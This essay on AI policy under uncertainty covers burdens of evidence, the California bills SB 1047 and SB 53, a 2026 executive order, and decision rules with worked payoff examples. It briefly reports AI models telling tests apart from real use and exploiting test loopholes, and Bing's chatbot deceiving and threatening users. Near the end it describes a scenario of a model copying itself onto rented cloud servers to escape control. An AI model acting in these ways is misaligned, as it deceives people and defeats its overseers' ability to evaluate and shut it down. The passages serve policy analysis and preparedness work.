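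Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't say how strong the evidence for it must be or what kind would count. A standard that required demonstrated harm would rule out every law against existential risk, while one that counted laboratory experiments and near misses might already allow some restrictions. Until someone specifies the standard, two people can accept it in principle and still disagree about nearly every proposal.

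They also worry about where extraordinary measures would end. They challenge supporters to say whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for each release or restrict the travel of leading researchers. They expect that, without clear limits, governments will demand more power as AI improves and keep it for whatever dual-use technology comes next. They cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of such control. The challenge to set limits is fair, and supporters can meet it by writing limits and an expiry date into the law. But the claim that powers will keep growing is itself a forecast, and the history they cite gives it mixed support. The encryption controls and Feinstein's bill both ended with less power than officials had first sought.

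### What these reasons cover

All three justifications are mainly about coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a license to develop AI models restricts freedom, while extra funding for defenses doesn't. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Narayanan co-wrote with sixteen others, reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Someone who uses the burden of evidence to oppose research funding or better security for hospitals is applying it where Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

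Disclosure laws fall in between, because requiring a company to publish its safety plans or pay a fine is mildly coercive. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection, because they expect these to help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or a superintelligence.

The justifications also don't support the claim that restrictions do harm. A defendant in a murder trial doesn't have to say who did it, but his lawyer needs evidence if she accuses the neighbor. Likewise, opponents of a licensing law can simply say that its supporters haven't justified it. If they add that the law would raise existential risk or deprive humanity of great benefits, they need evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people would forgo, so their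 position is stronger when they leave such forecasts out.

### The evidence dilemma

Waiting until supporters of a restriction can justify it can be risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its more than 100 expert contributors include Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

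The evidence varies widely between risks. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cyberattacks. For risks from future systems, they rely on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Some evidence may also become harder to get, because models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

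In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They put the burden on showing safety, the opposite of the rule that Narayanan and Kapoor want for governments. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, because a company restricting its own product isn't coercing the public. But it does show that people close to the technology sometimes find "we can't rule it out" a good enough reason to act.

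How long to wait depends on whether the evidence will arrive in time. Let *q* be the chance that, if a law is needed, clear evidence of this appears early enough to pass it. If the law isn't needed, waiting avoids the harm *W* of passing it by mistake. If it is needed and the evidence comes too late, people suffer the harm *M*. Waiting is then better on average when

$$p\,(1-q)\,M<(1-p)\,W$$

If there is a 5% chance that the law is needed and *M* is a hundred times *W*, waiting is better only when *q* is above 81%. If *M* is a thousand times *W*, *q* must be above 98%. These inputs are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using any value of *p*. But even someone who refuses to do the calculation has to form some view of *q* before advising a government to wait, and that view is also a forecast.

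The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that policymakers consider *q* directly, by asking whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in and whether anyone can speed it up. It warns that waiting for definitive evidence "may itself carry risks". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, funded the work, so readers who discount industry research because of who paid for it have the same reason for caution here. The question is useful regardless of the funder, because evidence about AI-assisted fraud arrives every month, while evidence that a model can defeat all human control might arrive only when one does so.

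### Why waiting may not produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments may have to regulate to get the evidence they want, because companies control much of it and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes deceived and threatened users when it launched in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published the cause. Lawyers also commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because a court may later read the documents. A company that follows this advice will have little to disclose even if the government asks.

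A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Similarly, a short run of AI models that have done no great harm does not rule out a large risk.

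Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. Narayanan isn't one of the five. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because scientists had already linked smoking to cancer in large studies by 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for "reasonably positive evidence". There is no comparable body of research on AI takeover.

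Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but draw the opposite conclusion about process rules because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

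They list fifteen goals for such rules. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, document how they would shut a system down, and let outsiders assess its risks. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and the United States had met one, by having a government AI safety institute.

One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do many of these things. That answer is weaker for a smaller company that has promised nothing, and an outside risk assessment costs much more than a registration form. Their proposal to let courts compare a developer's documents with its rivals' would also push companies to change what they do, so process and substance aren't always clearly separate.

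Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. The reply is convincing if officials respond sensibly to what they learn. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about expanding state power might expect officials to use a register of AI models for purposes nobody mentioned when they created it.

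The two sides want many of the same rules, although Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor as members of the camp that wants evidence first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for "evidence-seeking policies" and want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how much it helps people learn. They differ more over which evidence to seek. Casper and colleagues concentrate on what developers know about their most advanced systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little research on what happens after release, such as how criminals use AI.

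### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models, and companies supplying the computing power to train them, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Several of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill. In their letter, which Casper and colleagues quote, they said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. They also criticized the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and, in the same sentence, warned that it "could have unintended consequences". Those consequences were hypothetical too, since no state had ever passed such a law. The two fears weren't equally speculative, because economists know something about how regulation affects industries, but the quoted passages don't include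 that argument.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he said that any state approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that the bill wasn't informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He offered no trajectory analysis to support that guess. The objection is still a reasonable criticism of the bill's design, because a law meant to guard against speculative dangers should cover the most plausible ones.

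Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent while insisting on caution, and said that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable. A California State Assembly committee later read the veto as a response to the evidence dilemma. That reading seems fair, since Newsom then asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", according to another State Senate press release. The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had co-written *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

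Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they have incorporated recognized standards and best practices. It also creates a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties. In the same announcement, Wiener said the guardrails were there "to understand and reduce risk". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said the law would strengthen the state's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical safety incidents.

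The evidence may have grown stronger in the year between the two bills, but the bills alone don't show how much this contributed to the new law. A California Legislature analysis quotes Wiener's office as saying that the experts' report had emphasized "growing evidence" of severe risks, including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. The new law was also much milder. SB 1047 would have required safeguards, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The state may have applied a lower standard of evidence to SB 53, as Casper and colleagues would recommend for process rules.

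The experts' leaders said that SB 53 moved the state toward a principle of "trust but verify". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disputes the "verify" part in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". If companies report selectively, the law could add to the biased evidence that Casper and colleagues describe. The law may still be better than voluntary disclosure, since a company can now face a penalty for breaking its published promises.

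### The federal order of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) treats as a sharp change of policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that officials can't block a release.

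The order and the two California bills come out differently on Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it precautionary? | Yes | Partly, since it also covers incidents that have happened | Yes |
| Does it burden people not directly responsible? | Yes for misuse, less so for loss of control | The same, but the burden is lighter | Only if they agree to take part |
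| Does it bypass normal lawmaking? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it binding? | It would have been | Yes | No |

The order is the only one of the three that bypassed a legislature, but it is also the least coercive. Narayanan and Kapoor placed such voluntary evaluations low on their scale when the order was still a rumor. They were surely right, which suggests that how coercive a measure is matters more than how many features it has.

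The order lets officials collect evidence about cyberattacks without first proving that a model will cause harm, which partly meets the demand for evidence-seeking policy. But the public can't examine that evidence. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests that independent research centers that already work on secret government projects could assess the models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the testing framework it had completed in August.

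Secrecy is understandable for a test that might teach people how to attack computers, and it does little damage to public justification while the scheme is voluntary. At the end of September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). If a later administration used the same classified results to ban a model, it would be asking the public to accept a restriction without seeing the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would count against that ban even if the results were correct.

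## Choosing a policy without relying on a probability

A government that can't defend any particular p(doom) to its citizens still has to choose an AI policy, and passing no law is one of the choices. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that one policy is rarely best whatever AI turns out to be like. Decision theorists have therefore proposed rules that need only a range of probabilities, or none at all, but different rules often lead to different choices.

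### Four rules and one example

Suppose a government can let AI development proceed, let it proceed with safeguards, or halt it. If AI is benign, proceeding is worth 100 without safeguards and 95 with them. If AI is dangerous, proceeding is worth −1,000 without safeguards and −600 with them. Halting is worth 0 either way. The government thinks the probability *p* that AI is dangerous lies between 0.1% and 20%, and has no basis for preferring one number in that range to another. All these figures are invented.

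The expected value of proceeding is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and the others follow in the same way.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 98.9 | −120 | 120 |
| Safeguards | 95 | −600 | 94.3 | −44 | 44 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 |

Someone who follows the worst-case rule judges each policy at the probability that is worst for it, and so chooses halting. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to playing against an opponent who chooses the probability to hurt you. The main objection is that the rule ignores how good a policy might be at every other probability.

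The worst-case rule also tends to favor whichever option has a known result. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a government that knows how well off people are now and, from a vote, how many prefer a new policy, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. The rule keeps the old policy even if 99% prefer the new one, because the winners might gain almost nothing and the losers might lose everything. Halting has a similar advantage in the AI example, since its payoff is certain. If halting yielded −250 when AI is dangerous, perhaps because someone built it in secret, its worst expected value would be −50, and the rule would favor safeguards.

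The regret rule ranks policies by how far each could fall short of the best one available. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that regret measures how much worse a decision may be because the decision maker doesn't know the truth. If *p* is 20%, halting is best and safeguards fall 44 short of it. If *p* is 0.1%, proceeding is best and safeguards fall only 4.6 short. The maximum regret for safeguards is therefore 44, which is lower than for any other policy in the table, so the rule selects safeguards.

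A common objection to the regret rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which policy it selects. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash program worth 250 if AI is benign and −2,000 if it is dangerous. The program's largest regret is 200, so the rule rejects it. But at a 0.1% probability of danger the program would be worth about 248, which increases the regret of every other policy at that end of the range. The largest regret rises to 153 for safeguards and 149 for proceeding, so the rule now selects proceeding.

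In medicine, following the regret rule often means dividing patients between treatments. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 80%. If everyone gets A, the cure rate could be as much as 40 points lower than it would have been with B. If everyone gets B, it could be as much as 30 points lower than with A. By Manski's formula, a doctor should give B to four patients in seven and A to the rest, which reduces the largest possible shortfall to about 17 points. This advice is hard to apply to AI, because halting development in half the world wouldn't protect that half from extinction.

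Under the best-case rule, each policy is assessed at its most favorable probability, and proceeding has the best result. That would still be true if the loss from proceeding with dangerous AI were 5,000 instead of 1,000. Few people would defend this rule openly, but someone who argues only from the lowest estimate in a range is in effect using it.

Maximality, the most permissive rule, rejects a policy only if some other policy is better at every probability in the range. It rejects none of the three, because proceeding is best when *p* is below 1.2%, safeguards are best from there to 13.7%, and halting is best above that. The government therefore can't use the rule to choose among the three, but it can use it to reject bad proposals, such as safeguards that reduce the benefits to 95 and don't reduce the loss at all.

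*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a slightly stricter test, E-admissibility, which keeps a policy only if it is the best option at some probability. For example, suppose heavy safeguards are worth 40 if AI is benign and −280 if it is dangerous, and that they beat proceeding when the probability of danger is above 7.7%, ordinary safeguards when it is above 14.7%, and halting when it is below 12.5%. No single rival is better at every probability, so maximality keeps heavy safeguards. E-admissibility rejects them because ordinary safeguards are better below 14.7% and halting is better above 12.5%, which leaves no probability at which heavy safeguards are best.

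Anyone using these rules still has to judge how likely the danger is. With the bottom of the probability range fixed at 0.1%, the choice under the two cautious rules depends on the top of the range.

| Top of the range | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 10% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 20% | Halt | Safeguards |
| 100% | Halt | Halt |

A skeptic who says that the probability is *completely* unknown is in the last row, where both rules lead to a halt with these payoffs. To avoid this result, the skeptic must either defend an upper limit on the risk or argue that the payoffs are wrong.

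### How much depends on the payoffs

Let *B* be the benefit of proceeding if AI is benign, *L* the loss from proceeding if it is dangerous, and *K* the loss that happens in the dangerous case even under a halt. Halting beats proceeding when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+L-K}$$

In the original example this threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. If the benefits are a tenth as large, it falls to 10/1,010, or 1.0%. Anyone who sets aside the most ambitious benefit forecasts for lack of evidence therefore has less reason to accept a risk for the sake of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that modest benefits and low risk go together, because we should expect both if AI is a normal technology. That may be right, but it relies on a judgment about which future is likely.

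If halting yields −200 in the dangerous case, the threshold rises only from 9.1% to 11.1%, because a halt still prevents four-fifths of the loss. If a halt prevented only a tenth, so that *K* is 900, the threshold would be 50%. Someone who doubts that a halt would work can therefore oppose one while thinking the risk is very high.

No rule solves the problem of possibilities that nobody has thought of. Manski notes that decision theory doesn't deal with them and assumes people can list every possible state of the world. Carpenter and colleagues' doubt about listing AI's possible harms therefore counts against the regret and worst-case rules as much as against expected values. The example above avoids this problem only by grouping every bad outcome as "dangerous" and giving them all the same payoff.

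Carpenter and colleagues propose insurance exercises in which one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes while underwriters separately estimate the odds and the losses. Repeating the exercises would gradually identify catastrophes that no one had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues think this could also restrain pessimism, because a catastrophe may seem less plausible once someone has to explain each step. The estimates would still be judgments, but a legislator could see what each one was based on.

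### When wider uncertainty raises the expected loss

Some climate researchers argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to act. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) considered how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They kept the average forecast at 3 °C but widened the spread around it from a standard deviation of 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C. The chance of warming above 5 °C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of staying below 2 °C rose by more percentage points, from about 1% to 42.5%, so the wider forecast might seem more comforting.

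It isn't, if damage accelerates as the planet warms. In their illustration, damage is the square of the warming, so four degrees does four times as much harm as two. For any such forecast,

$$\text{expected damage}=\text{mean}^2+\text{variance}$$

This gives 9.25 for the narrow forecast and 15.25 for the wide one. Their simulation with random samples gave 9.27 and 14.83. The extra harm in the hot cases outweighs the harm avoided in the mild ones. They conclude that people who appeal to uncertainty should be more worried about unabated emissions.

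The argument doesn't apply to uncertainty about p(doom) itself. In the payoff example, the expected value of proceeding falls in a straight line as *p* rises, so it is −10 whether *p* is known to be 10% or is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The argument works only if damage accelerates as something else increases, such as how capable AI becomes.

Extinction differs from warming because the damage has a maximum. Suppose that AI becomes uncontrollable once its capability passes 100 on some scale, and that forecasts of its capability follow a bell curve. If the expected level is 80, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises the chance of passing 100 from 2.3% to 15.9%. If the expected level is 120, the same change lowers the chance from 97.7% to 84.1%. Wider uncertainty should therefore make people who expect AI to remain safe more worried and people who expect doom slightly less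 worried.

The same reasoning applies to benefits that accelerate. If AI raises growth to 5% a year, the economy will be 4.3 times larger in thirty years. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the economy will be 9.2 times larger on average, because growth compounds. An optimist could cite this as a reason to welcome uncertainty if extra money were worth the same to everyone, but it usually matters less to people who are already rich. If each doubling of income is worth the same, the uncertain future is slightly worse, with an average of 2.06 doublings instead of 2.11. Whether uncertainty favors speed or caution therefore depends on the shapes of both the harm and benefit curves, and nobody has measured either for advanced AI.

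Lewandowsky and colleagues also hold the average forecast fixed as the spread grows, so their argument does not work against a skeptic who doubts that there is a usable average.

### Spreading belief over several models

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls himself an agnostic about existential risk and argues that agnostics should take it seriously. One could estimate the risk by noting that humanity has never wiped itself out, by deferring to experts, or by judging the arguments directly. Because we see no sign of alien civilizations, one could also suspect that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. Someone who doesn't know which method is right should give each some weight, and a few of them imply a high risk.

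If you give 10% of your belief to a model in which the risk is 10%, your overall estimate is at least 1%. To get below 0.1%, you would have to give that pessimistic model less than 1% of your belief, which requires confidence that an agnostic doesn't have. Chappell considers any estimate from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the risk of existential catastrophe of any kind this century. He leans toward 1% and admits that the numbers are basically made up. He compares the risk to that of a nuclear power plant, which should have safety engineers even if an accident is very unlikely. He wants society to spend more than a trivial amount on the problem, but not nearly everything.

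In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, from January 2026, he makes a shorter case about AI. He argues that artificial superintelligence is only a matter of time, that we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. He thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of extinction, so the argument also needs a substantial chance that its arrival would go badly.

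A critic in the comments replied that the chance in any given decade is far below 1%, because current AI lacks abilities that general intelligence requires. The critic quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do. Progress must have seemed fast to her, but the first general-purpose digital computer wasn't built for another century. Chappell answered that she should still have thought her own time unusually likely to bring rapid progress, even if she was 99% sure it would soon hit an obstacle. His reply seems right. The critic's estimate depends on being almost certain that current methods won't lead to general intelligence, and progress since January has made that harder to believe.

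Another commenter objected that humility has limits, since most non-Hindus don't feel obliged to give Hinduism's account of the universe at least a 1% chance, even though more than a billion people believe it. The commenter also called a 2% forecast of superintelligence within a decade unfalsifiable, because ten years without it would hardly count against the forecast. That is true, but it is equally true of a 0.002% forecast. The Hinduism objection is more serious because it shows that someone has to decide which models deserve any weight. A defender of Chappell replied that several leading AI scientists are worried and that near-term superintelligence, unlike the supernatural, doesn't conflict with known science.

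Manski's account of climate models raises another problem with averaging. Scientists often average the predictions of dozens of models, but those models are only the ones whose teams chose to take part. An average can also look better than it is. If one model predicts 2 degrees, another predicts 4 and the truth is 2, their squared errors are 0 and 4, which average 2. The combined prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1, which is lower than that average but still worse than the first model's error. Manski and two colleagues prefer to keep all the credible models separate and choose a climate policy by the regret rule. Chappell could do the same. If the range is 0.1% to 5% and the payoffs are those in the example, safeguards are the better choice under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule, so his practical conclusion doesn't depend on the average.

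An agnostic also has to give weight to hopeful models, in which AI cures many diseases, and to models in which a halt backfires. These models count against using Chappell's argument to support a ban, but much less against using it to support research funding, which would cost little even if the hopeful models are right.

### What a spending estimate depends on

Chappell doesn't say how much society should spend, but Jones (2025) estimates an amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, using the method US agencies apply to safety rules. The agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doubts the amount was ideal.

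How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and even unlimited spending could eliminate only half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation includes only the people alive now.

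Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, or about $850 a year per American, in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%.

His estimate depends heavily on the assumed risk, so it can't replace a probability. With his other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP if it is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Each simulation finds what people should spend if they know the true inputs, so the 8.1% average may differ from what they should spend without knowing them.

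The least certain input may be how well spending works. A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that companies and universities already spend heavily on AI safety. Chappell said he didn't know enough about the field to judge. If the commenter is right, even a large risk might justify little extra spending. Jones's approximate formula supports this, since it puts the best amount at zero when the effectiveness of spending is cut to a fifth of its main value. However, his full calculation still gives 7.2% when effectiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

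Jones's result still helps answer people who assume that only concern for trillions of future lives could justify large efforts against extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of distant generations alone, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

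### Policies that help in either future

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also doubt that compromise will work, because a measure that helps contain a superintelligence may make a normal technology more dangerous, and vice versa. They want governments to prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

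Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They divide resilience measures into four groups:

- **Protecting society generally:** for example, supporting a free press and fair labor markets, which would help against many shocks besides AI.
- **Building the capacity to respond:** funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government, requiring transparency from developers and improving international cooperation.
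- **Direct defenses:** early warning systems, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it:** promoting competition, releasing open models, making AI widely available for defense, and having several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they should help whatever AI becomes. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Suppose a package of such measures is worth 101 if AI is benign and −900 if it is dangerous. In both cases it is better than proceeding without it. But if the chance of danger is 20%, its expected value is about −99, compared with −44 for the safeguards in the example. A government that adopts the package may still need to decide whether to add stricter rules.

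The fourth group is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor say it will help if AI is a normal technology, as they assume, but could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong. It therefore fails their own test of robustness. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously, but reject nonproliferation partly because it would do harm if AI is a normal technology. Robustness can't explain why they treat the two policies differently, because both help in one future and hurt in the other.

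They could give two other reasons. One is that nonproliferation limits people's freedom and releasing open models doesn't, which is part of their view of what governments may do. The other is that they think AI is more likely to be normal than not, which is a judgment of probability even without a number. Englander suggests that policies should also help if the risk is high. That test would support the first three groups and leave the fourth in dispute.

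Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tested whether governments could choose preparations without estimating likelihoods. They wrote varied scenarios for four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario. Britain's pandemic planning shows why the scenarios should vary. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

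They ranked the abilities by several rules, including one that favored whatever helped most often without backfiring and one based only on the worst scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright, which ranked shutting down a deployed system first. If the rules' agreement holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be.

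The evidence for that is still slight. The team itself rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. The rules also used the same ratings, so some agreement was likely from the start. The exercise didn't consider whether to halt AI development, and people who agree on how to prepare for a crisis may still disagree about that.

### Keeping options open

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Such readiness is worth more when the alternative is hard to undo. Suppose the government in the example can wait a few years, giving up a tenth of AI's benefits, and will then know whether AI is dangerous. It can then proceed and gain 90 if AI is benign, or halt and lose nothing if it isn't. The expected value of waiting is 90(1 − *p*), which is 89.9 at a risk of 0.1% and 72 at 20%. Waiting does better than any of the three original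 policies under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule. If the government learns nothing during those years, though, it has lost part of the benefits and faces the same choice again.

More detailed economic models also include delay as an option. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when the damage it might do is irreversible. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends an earlier model by Jones to allow for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk from it. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety.

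The same reasoning can favor waiting to regulate. A law written too early may lock in categories that soon stop making sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of labeling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk", when those fields include both life-changing decisions and simple tasks such as reading scanned text. A government that waits can write a better law, as long as nothing irreversible happens first.

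"Wait and see" can therefore do harm whether it is applied to building AI or to regulating it. People can still build a powerful AI system after a delay, but someone who has died of a disease it would have cured can't be brought back. A legislature can also pass a postponed law later, but perhaps too late to matter. Each side needs to compare how much harm the delay would do and how hard each mistake would be to reverse. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement or give it an expiry date, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. This makes open releases the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group, since readiness to change course won't help much after a release. Having several regulators is easier to undo.

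An "if-then commitment" is one way to keep options open on both sides. A developer or government agrees in advance to respond in a specific way if a specific warning sign appears. For example, if tests show that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer must improve security before releasing it. The agreement imposes few limits until the sign appears, and nobody has to predict when it will. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers now set very different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. People may also argue about whether the sign has appeared, as they did about the probability.

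An option to stop also has to exist in practice. Mengesha and colleagues describe a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. To shut it down, a government would need to know who would detect the escape, which agency was in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to make the cloud company act. In their first ratings, governments couldn't use most of the necessary abilities in time unless they had prepared beforehand.
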